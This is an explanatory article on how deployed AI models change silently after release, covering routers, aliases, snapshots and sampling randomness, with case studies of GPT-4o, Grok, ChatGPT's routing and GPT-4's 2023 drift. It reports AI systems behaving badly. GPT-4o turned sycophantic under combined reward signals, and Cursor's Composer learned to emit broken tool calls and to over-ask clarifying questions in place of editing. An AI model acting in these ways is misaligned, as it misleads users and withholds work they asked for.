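# Provenance and Record-Keeping for AI Models That Change After Deployment

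## What makes up a deployed AI model, and when is it a new version?

Provenance is the documented origin of a thing and the people and processes that made, changed and held it. Tracing it is harder for an AI model than for a painting or a tissue sample, because companies keep altering a model after they release it. They retrain it, rewrite its instructions, send requests to a different version and replace the software around it, often without changing its name. Other people write safety reports, audits, complaints and scientific papers about the model, and each document applies to the model as it was on a particular day. Record-keeping for AI models means preserving enough evidence of what was running, and when, for a later reader to match such a document to the system its author examined.

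The nonprofit TAIRC gives an example in *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*. A public agency tests a language model on Friday. On Monday, its staff repeat the test on what looks like the same model and get materially different answers. The company may have updated the model, pointed the model's name at another version, revised a safety policy, or changed the model's access to tools. The difference could also be due to chance or a flaw in the agency's test. Without a record of versions, the agency cannot tell which of these is the cause.

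### From a question to an answer

So many explanations are possible because a chatbot has many parts. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back.

Her message may first go to a router, software that picks which model answers it. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated list of changes written for users, the router sent conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models until an October 2025 update sent them to GPT-5 Instant instead. In March 2026 OpenAI added GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model not on the menu, as a fallback for paying users who hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two people who picked the same menu entry could therefore get answers from different models.

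OpenAI then puts its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions on matters such as tone and tool use, before the woman's question.

The combined text goes to the weights, the billions of numbers that training has set and that people usually mean by "the model". The computer uses them to give every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

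pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

It draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature, a sampling setting. The lower the temperature, the more probability the highest-scoring token gets. Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how much reasoning the model produces before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the developer page for a model released in July 2026, lists six levels from "none" to "max".

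If the model's output includes a request for a web search, OpenAI's software runs the search and adds the results to the text, so the advice on ibuprofen depends partly on what the search returned at that moment. The provider can also block or replace a reply using safety filters, which are separate classifiers that score the question or the answer. The serving software loads the weights onto chips, groups requests from many users, encodes images and shortens long conversations.

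Together, these parts make up the configuration, which is everything that determines what a user is served. The company that develops or serves the model is the provider. A hospital that builds the model into its own patient app would be a deployer. It would add its own system prompt, tools and filters, so the provider and the hospital would each set part of the patient's configuration.

### What changes after release

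Providers can alter the weights by repeating post-training, the stage in which they adjust an already trained model with examples and feedback. OpenAI did this to its everyday chat models several times in 2026. Its system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document describing a model's testing, risks and limits, covers an August update and includes scores for three successive versions of an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant. On deliberately difficult prompts about gore, the share of acceptable answers was 0.604 for the original, 0.797 after the May update and 0.827 after the June update. On sexual content, the shares were 0.836, 0.989 and 0.970. OpenAI notes that such scores vary somewhat from run to run, but the increases between the original and the May update are large. Someone who cites "GPT-5.5 Instant" without a date could mean any of the three versions.

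Other changes leave the weights alone. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it labelled a system prompt update. On 10 January, it had shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered a third, Extended, the longest of the three. Subscribers who chose Extended got less thinking time than before until OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. A provider that records only the changes it approves will miss accidental ones like this.

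The provider may also quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. This rounds each weight slightly and makes the model cheaper and faster to run.

The date alone does not always identify which configuration a person used, because providers may serve different versions to different users or reverse an update. In an A/B test, a provider serves two variants to different users at the same time and compares the results. In a gradual rollout, it moves users to the new version in stages. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026, it warned in its release notes that some Plus and Pro subscribers might see it in place of GPT-6.1 Sol. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

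Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is the extreme case. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) and derives rewards from them, for example from whether a user kept an edit or sent an annoyed follow-up. It then updates the weights, runs the new checkpoint through a suite of tests and deploys it if they show no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours. Cursor works this quickly because learning works better when the model being trained is the same, or nearly the same,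 as the one that produced the data.

Cursor says it can deploy a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours, all behind an option called "Auto", but it doesn't say how many it has shipped. A/B tests on Composer 1.5 showed modest average gains, with edits surviving in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups falling by 3.13%. Particular behaviors could change much more. At one stage, Cursor discarded training examples that contained invalid tool calls, so Composer was not penalized for them and learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At another, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the editing rate dropped until staff noticed the trend in monitoring and changed the reward. A customer who complained that Composer "keeps asking questions instead of doing the work" would have been describing a real version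 of the product, but that version might have been replaced by the evening.

### Names that stay put and names that move

Providers let developers refer to a model by a snapshot identifier or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of the weights with its own identifier, which traditionally includes a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a different snapshot over time. Developers "pin" a model when they use a snapshot's identifier. The three large American providers follow different rules for these names, and the form of a name does not reliably show which rule applies.

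Anthropic makes the firmest promise: in *Model IDs and versioning*, current as of November 2026, it commits to never updating the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier and to releasing any new version under a new one. Before the 4.6 generation, Anthropic's model identifiers included dates, and the shorter names were aliases that it typically pointed to a new snapshot within a week of release, as its *Models overview* explained in 2025. Since the 4.6 generation, the dateless name has identified one fixed snapshot. This means claude-sonnet-4-5 can be pointed to a new snapshot but claude-sonnet-4-6 cannot, though a reader couldn't tell this from the names. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer names can change snapshots.

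Google sorts its Gemini model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It says stable models "usually don't change". Names that end in "latest" are aliases, and Google changes the model they point to with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. For example, it pointed gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3.5-flash on 19 May 2026, according to a copy of its changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). The emails go to developers, and people who use a finished product may get no notice. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, 9to5Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app gave no sign of the change.

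OpenAI's practice is the least uniform. It has long offered dated snapshots, but the only snapshot it lists for GPT-5.6 Sol is the undated gpt-5.6-sol, even though the page says that snapshots let a developer "lock in a specific version". The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the page for the alias chat-latest, which OpenAI says it will update regularly and which has no fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers shows that the company introduced chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and changed what it points to on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI also changed its description of the target, from the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the newest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers in August.

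Developers have complained about this for some time. When OpenAI changed an earlier alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, in March 2025, it had no dated version ready, and Willison (2025) remarked that its release notes amounted to one tweet. On OpenAI's forum, one developer asked in *Where can I check the model alias updates?* when gpt-4o had begun to point to its August 2024 snapshot. The reply was a table that listed what each alias pointed to but not when it had changed. Another developer, in *Feature Request*, asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model so that the behaviour behind published results would not change. This developer wanted the hidden system prompt to stay fixed but did not ask to see it.

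Anthropic's guarantee for a pinned identifier covers less than it seems to, because it excludes the serving infrastructure. Anthropic says the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic may change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. All three are part of the configuration in the full sense, so Anthropic is using that word more narrowly when it promises not to change the configuration. It does not say whether switching to a quantised copy would count as a change to the configuration or to the serving infrastructure.

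A deployed model can change significantly without getting a new name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures, but kept the same identifiers. OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations, in effect conceding that results from those three days might no longer hold. Pinning a version also doesn't prevent changes to the web pages that a search tool retrieves, and it stops working when the provider retires the model.

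### Why identical requests can get different answers

An unchanged configuration will not always give the same answer to the same prompt. The main reason is sampling. The computer draws each token at random from a distribution, so two runs can diverge at any token. A developer can often set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the top-scoring token, but small differences remain. Computers round as they add, so the result depends on the order of addition. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, as can a different model of chip. The discrepancy is tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the software picks,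 and every later token may then differ. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI removed the custom temperature setting and access to token probabilities, so developers can neither turn off the randomness nor see the probabilities directly. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed, and a fixed version is better thought of as a set of probabilities over answers.

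### Three tests of "the same version"

Three possible tests for whether two systems are the same version give different results in ordinary cases. The first requires the weights to be identical, bit for bit. The second requires the whole configuration to be identical, from the router to the serving software. The third compares only behaviour. Write P(y | x) for the probability that one system gives output y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the same probability in the other system. Under this test, the two are the same version if P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt and every output, or P = Q for short.

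| Case | Same weights? | Same configuration? | P = Q? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider edits the system prompt | Yes | No | No, though many prompts may show no difference |
| The provider serves a quantised copy | No | No | Close, rarely exact |
| The provider moves an alias to a new snapshot | No | No | Almost never |
| A retrained model passes the same tests as the old one | No | No | Unknown |

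The prompt edit is the strongest argument against using weights alone to decide whether a model is a new version. By that test, GPT-5.2 Instant was the same model before and after 22 January, although OpenAI had edited its prompt so that people would notice a difference in conversation. The test can also count two models as different when they behave the same. If an engineer reorders the internal units of a neural network and reorders their connections to match, the file of weights changes but the function the network computes does not, apart from rounding. The test is easy to apply, though, because a provider can compare two files in seconds by computing a short fingerprint of each.

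P = Q comes closest to what users care about, but nobody can establish it in full. GPT-5.6 Sol accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, which allows too many possible prompts to test them all, so outsiders can only estimate from samples whether two systems agree. A few thousand test questions can show that the retrained model in the last row matches its predecessor on those questions, and perhaps on others like them. The image bug in GPT-6 shows that a difference can be limited to some kinds of input, since an evaluator who tested only with text would presumably have seen no change on 25 September.

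Exact equality is too strict a test of whether two models are the same, because a quantised model will almost always differ a little from the original, and one set of weights may give slightly different results on two kinds of chip. A tolerance would treat P and Q as the same if they differ by less than some small amount, but small differences can add up over a chain of versions. Version A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are plainly different. Cursor checks for significant regressions every five hours, so its model could pass every check and still change a lot in a month, unless someone also compares the newest checkpoint with one from weeks before.

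The moved alias is easy to judge by all three tests, but it is also the case most likely to mislead a reader, because only the name has stayed the same.

Configuration is the best of the three for keeping records. It is a finite list that a provider can write down, and it includes the prompt edit, which the weights test misses. It is too sensitive, however, because applied strictly it would count a server restart with a trivial software patch as a new version, and a busy service might go through dozens of versions in a day. Giving each part its own identifier solves this, since someone investigating a bad medical answer can then see that the weights and prompt stayed fixed while a filter changed. Measured differences in behaviour belong beside the entry, as evidence of how much the change mattered.

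Software engineers often use version numbers to show whether an update will break programs that rely on the software. In semantic versioning, a release has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. Maintainers raise the first for a change that breaks such programs, the second for a compatible addition and the third for a bug fix. The scheme requires a statement of what the software will do, called a declared interface, because otherwise users can't tell what counts as a break. A model has this kind of interface only for technical details such as the names and formats of the fields in a request. OpenAI applies semantic versioning to its software libraries, but *Backward compatibility*, a 2025 page of its reference manual, classed changes in model behaviour between snapshots as non-breaking. Under this rule, the same prompt may work differently when a developer moves from one GPT-4o snapshot to the next,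 and the change still counts as non-breaking.

The closest thing to a declared interface for a model's behaviour is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company intends its models to behave, whose revisions OpenAI dates and summarises. However, how likely a model is to follow the document differs from one version to the next. There is also no clear line between a fix and a breaking change. Shorter answers are an improvement for most readers but a fault for a program that relies on a full explanation. The numbers in names like Claude Opus 4.8 show the order and rough importance of releases, but a developer cannot infer from them whether old prompts will still work. Semantic versioning can work on a smaller scale. A deployer that writes its own tests and decides in advance which failures it will not tolerate has declared an interface and can number its releases against it, though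 the numbers will be of little use to anyone who uses the model differently.

### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

Most of these problems appeared in one product in the summer of 2026. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of three models: the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI released them generally on 9 July. On 6 August, it gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated Sol, only in the Chat part of ChatGPT, with more focused answers, fewer factual errors and a slider for reasoning effort (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Work, its mode for longer professional tasks, kept the earlier Sol. Luna was split in the same way, so from that day the names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna each referred to two different models in service.

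Suppose someone reports a harmful answer from "GPT-5.6 Sol" on 10 August. If they were using Chat on a Plus account, they had the updated model, but if they were using Codex, they had the earlier one. If they called gpt-5.6-sol through OpenAI's API, they very probably had the earlier one too. This is an inference from two facts: OpenAI recorded changes of price and speed for that name in August but no change of model, and the only name it switched to a different model on 6 August was chat-latest.

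OpenAI addressed the ambiguity in the system card for the update, which labels the models July and August, after their months of release, and states that the new ones do not replace the old. In one of the card's tests, the model is given five similar candidate proteins and asked which will bind to a target; Sol (July) scored 7.6% and Sol (August) 5.27%. On a test of designing DNA sequences that outdo those of a standard program, they scored 13.7% and 12.55%. All four scores are far below the levels that would concern OpenAI (30% and 90%) and come without margins of error, so they are weak evidence about whether the two models differ in biology. Still, separate labels take little effort and make such a comparison possible.

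The rest of the system card is harder to attribute to a single model. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests on "near-final" checkpoints, and explained that it had added no new training aimed at cyber skills between those and the launch models. It skipped the tests of AI self-improvement, saying that the August Sol had similar capabilities to the July one. It also skipped a third biology test, because the result could not have changed the overall verdict, and referred readers to the July model's score. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that part of the safety case for the August model depends on evidence from related models and on a judgement that the retrained model is similar enough, which is the last row of the table above.

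The tested configuration also differed from the served one. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there, and without the system-level safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. It ran the capability tests at maximum effort. The card therefore has no scores for the middle settings, which subscribers could also select. These differences may matter in practice. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the last GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.901 for the August Sol, a statistically significant difference, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model on live users. It said it would investigate the disparity.

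Reconstructing this history would have required several documents. The announcement and the system card describe the split between products, and the changelog records the move of chat-latest. A copy of the *Model Release Notes* from 22 August has entries for 9 July and 18 August but none for the new Sol, although OpenAI also keeps a separate page of release notes for ChatGPT. None of these documents can establish which model answered a particular question. That requires a log, in which software automatically records the time of each request, the model's identifier and perhaps the settings. For some older aliases, OpenAI returned the exact snapshot name with every response, and developers could save it. If a log entry contained only "GPT-5.6 Sol", a reader could not tell whether the July or the August model had answered, unless the entry also recorded the product through which the request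 came.

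## What has happened when models changed without clear notice?

Someone who finds "GPT-5.6 Sol" in a log from August 2026 can look up OpenAI's explanation of the two models the name referred to. Users have often had less information. In several well-documented cases, a chatbot's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same, and the company explained the change only after people complained.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

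GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch. For each update, staff tried many small training changes separately, then combined them and tested the resulting model.

OpenAI began releasing the last of these updates on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took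 about 24 hours.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's training software scores each response on several reward signals, and the total depends on how much weight each signal gets:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As a made-up example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, and each of two new signals adds 0.2 to the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores higher with either new signal alone, at 0.8 to 0.7, but lower with both, at 0.8 to 0.9.

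The standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test results and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought that the biggest mistake was favouring the metrics over the testers' concerns. The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching sycophancy because one of the things it measured was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just started using to train the model.

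OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it had described the changes in too little detail in its release notes. In its first explanation, published the day after the rollback began, it mostly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its fuller explanation on 2 May, it promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

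The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout. A conversation saved on 28 April could have come from the new weights with the emergency prompt or from the restored weights, depending on when the rollback reached that user. Readers can reconstruct the order of events from OpenAI's account, but not which version an individual had that day.

### Grok's system prompt, 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers questions in public on Musk's social network X. Three times in 2025, the company traced an embarrassing change in Grok's answers to its system prompt.

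In February, Grok stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had changed the prompt to shield the two men, and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote in a post preserved by Willison (2025) that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the instruction, but Grok's answers on the subject remained softer, and in April tests it still did not repeat the old criticism, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other hidden control. This is possible, but Grok also appeared to search X for relevant posts before it answered, so its sources may have changed as well. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to someone who called for more openness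 about controls other than the prompt.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that a baseball podcast got such a reply when it asked about a player's statistics. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the behaviour that day. The next evening, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person who made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person.

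xAI restored the old prompt and promised to stop employees from changing it without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history. Meanwhile, X appeared to be deleting the replies in question, so some of the evidence of what Grok had written was disappearing. On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought that the altered instructions might have caused this too, since they reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, but xAI had not confirmed a connection.

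Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompts telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". On 10 July, Willison guessed that the new line, which anyone could read on GitHub, had caused the problem.

xAI's own investigation pointed elsewhere. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that fed into Grok had brought back a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this sentence did not appear anywhere in the history of prompts that xAI had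 published. The company copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to make the process automatic.

Two months after xAI promised to publish its prompts, its public history looked complete but wasn't, and a careful reader used it to reach a different explanation from the company's. This is the most useful detail in the Grok cases for anyone designing a record. An incomplete log can mislead people more than no log, because they have a reason to trust it.

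xAI published the new prompt after the incident and posted further edits in mid-July. One dealt with an odd after-effect. When people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. For this fault to appear, nobody at xAI had to change anything, because the search results had changed.

It is also unclear how much of Grok's July behaviour the prompt explains. The Decoder reported that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it too credulous to accept this, arguing that a small edit to the prompt would not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, Grok's training had left it unusually easy to push in that direction, and a full history of its prompts would explain only part of its behaviour.

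### ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o or another model noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different one. OpenAI had begun testing a router that sent messages to a stricter model when the topic seemed sensitive or emotional. It had announced in a blog post that it would use similar routing for users in "acute distress", but, as The Decoder reported, the system covered a much wider range of conversations and did not notify users when it switched models.

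Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router routed each message separately and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. A long conversation could therefore include a few replies from a model the user had not picked, and someone who later read the transcript would have no reason to suspect it.

Users tried to work out for themselves what triggered a switch between models. They identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and another, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", that seemed to handle requests for something potentially illegal. A technical review by a user called Lex found that harmless personal messages, and questions about the model's own persona or awareness, also often triggered a switch. Because these users couldn't see the system's rules, their findings are better evidence that switching was common than of what exactly triggered it.

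Many paying users were furious. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who called the menu of models "basically UI theater" and notes that subscribers could not turn the router off. A reasonable case for the router is that a person in crisis may need a more careful answer than their chosen model would give. That does not explain why OpenAI did not label the replies, though a label might upset someone in distress or help people evade the safeguard.

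In December 2025, OpenAI removed the general GPT-5 router for free users and those on its cheapest plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes the removal as quiet and the reasons as mostly commercial. OpenAI cited user feedback. A source told WIRED that slow reasoning models had hurt the number of daily users. These models also cost more to run. Shortly after the router's launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had raised the share of free users using reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

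Free users lost the routing of messages that showed signs of distress along with the rest of the routing. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety benchmarks. Whether or not that justification is sufficient, a product decision had, as a side effect, ended a safety measure for hundreds of millions of people. A researcher who studied in October how ChatGPT treats people in distress, and repeated the study in January, would need to know about this change to interpret any difference in the results.

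### GPT-5.6 on the screen, GPT-5.5-mini in the metadata, summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, some ChatGPT subscribers saved their browser's traffic with the server to a file and found that the "model_slug" field matched the model they had selected but the "resolved_model_slug" field did not. In the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* on OpenAI's forum, subscribers reported selecting GPT-5.6 Pro and finding "gpt-5-5-mini" in the resolved field. The interface still showed the Pro model, with no message about a usage limit or a fallback. One subscriber had been reporting the problem to customer support since 10 July, the day after GPT-5.6's general release.

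Many similar complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol's Thinking modes followed in August. In one of the more precise ones, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user gives the identifier of a request made on 23 August at 13:27:20 GMT. Its metadata listed GPT-5.6 Thinking as the requested model and GPT-5.5-mini as the resolved one. The user saw routing return to normal on 26 August, between about 13:00 and 17:30 Shanghai time.

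*August 26 Update*, a user's post, reports that OpenAI acknowledged a regression (a fault introduced by a change) that had unintentionally moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini. According to the post, OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, and the post dates the fix to 25 August. *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* gives the same second-hand figure, but it is not independent confirmation. One person probably wrote both posts, since they describe the same iPad, browser version and failed attempt at a 20,000-word story. The claim that OpenAI deployed a fix has better support, because a reply in the routing thread mentions one that had helped some users.

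Some downgrades were deliberate. OpenAI's forum staff closed the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* by explaining that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of "account activity", even for paying subscribers. They said they could not give details of the checks. The help page *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists failed logins, access from unknown locations and possible violations of OpenAI's terms among the reasons for a limit. One user whose metadata showed GPT-5.5-mini saw no explanation for four days, until a banner about suspicious activity appeared.

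The distinction matters because a software fault calls for a fix and perhaps a refund, while a wrongly flagged account calls for an appeal. The metadata looked the same in both cases because the field recorded which model the system had selected but not why. Other clues are weak. One subscriber could not get the Pro model on several of their own accounts but used it for five days on a friend's account on the same device, which suggests a limit on the subscriber's accounts. But the regression might have affected some accounts far more than others, which an average of 3% would not reveal.

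Even the meaning of "resolved_model_slug" is partly an inference. One subscriber asked OpenAI whether GPT-5.5-mini had processed the affected requests. The field's name, the near-instant replies and the reported acknowledgement suggest that it had.

ChatGPT had other problems at the same time. Its Thinking mode had an outage of almost three hours on 20 August, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated Errors for Thinking mode in ChatGPT* (2026), and users complained of files reported as missing and long tasks that stopped after about 25 minutes. *August 26 Update* is careful not to blame the router for all of these problems, but many others did blame it for all of them.

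### The cases compared

| Case | What changed | Name users saw | Notice at the time | Who noticed | How long it lasted | What the provider later disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, then system prompt | GPT-4o | No proactive announcement; thin release notes | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About five days, including the rollback | Detailed account of training, tests and the decision to launch |
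| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Grok | None | Users | Briefly, though softer answers persisted | That an employee had made the change |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Grok | None | Users and a reporter | A few hours | Time of the change; prompts on GitHub |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that added old instructions to the prompt | Grok | None for the change xAI blamed | Users | 16 hours | Times, the text blamed and a new prompt |
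| Safety router, September 2025 | Router | The model the user had picked | Blog post about distress; nothing on screen | Users | Removed for free users in December; kept for Plus and Pro | General purpose, but not the full rules |
| GPT-5.5-mini, summer 2026 | Router, account limits or both | GPT-5.6 | None for most who complained | Users who read network traffic | First reports on 10 July; reported fix on 25 August | A fault affecting about 3% of turns, according to users; no details of account checks |

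After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. That promise would not have prevented the later cases, because a company cannot announce a fault before it knows about it, and announcing that a router exists does not show users which messages it redirected.

### Complaints without evidence

These cases came to light because people complained, but most complaints of this kind rest on much weaker evidence. Users often say that a company has "nerfed" a model, meaning made it less capable, based only on a run of bad answers. Chance alone will produce many such runs. If a model fails one task in ten and a thousand people each give it twenty tasks in a day, they will see two failures on average, but about 43 of them will see five or more, and those people are the most likely to post about it.

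Another common kind of evidence is a model's description of itself. In *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, a Plus subscriber relies mainly on the model identifying itself as GPT-5.5 and giving an older training cutoff date. A model can get both wrong because it generates them the same way as any other text. The subscriber may have been right, but the post would look much the same if nothing had changed.

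Providers can't easily refute these complaints either. To show that a user's model did not change on a given day, OpenAI would need a log of the configuration behind that user's requests, and it would have to let someone see it. Without this, users can only take a denial on trust, and they have reasons to doubt it. Subscribers who felt in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 Thinking had become lazier on its Extended setting were right. So were some of the users who complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the company acknowledged faults from March and April 2026.

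In August 2026, people on OpenAI's forum answered complaints about GPT-5.6 by saying that outputs vary and that models often misstate their own names. Both points are true, but they apply whether OpenAI had rerouted a user to another model or the user had gotten poor outputs by chance. The best evidence of rerouting was an undocumented field in the network traffic, which few people would think to check.

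## Can outsiders detect a change that nobody announced?

Usually, no field in the network traffic names the model, so an outsider who suspects a change has only the model's answers as evidence. Since 2023, researchers have developed statistical tests to detect such changes. The best tests cost little to run and can detect very small changes, but they work on developer APIs and barely work on chat apps.

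### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no.

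GPT-4's behavior changed just as much on other tasks. It directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. On a survey of public opinion, it gave an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June. The share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was becoming less capable, but the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they argued that a model's capabilities come mainly from its first, expensive round of training, which companies don't repeat, while later fine-tuning changes how the model behaves and can hide an ability without removing it. In the coding test, for example, the June version had put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running, and the study had not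 checked whether the code inside was correct. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, they found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% to 70%.

The critics' other main objection was that the original test of whether GPT-4 could identify primes used only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version was doing the calculation.

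The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers were composite. The June figure fits the critics' account, since a model that calls every number composite will be right half the time. The March figure doesn't fit as well, because a model that calls every number prime should also score 50%. The March model probably scored higher because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5 and were easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30. The March model could apparently recognize the easy composites, but the June model, which answered without any working, could not or did not. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

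OpenAI offered the two snapshots openly under different names, so the researchers knew from the start that they were comparing two versions, and the study didn't test detection either. Their most useful step for later work on detection was running each version twice. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Only the difference beyond this ordinary variation is evidence that a model has changed.

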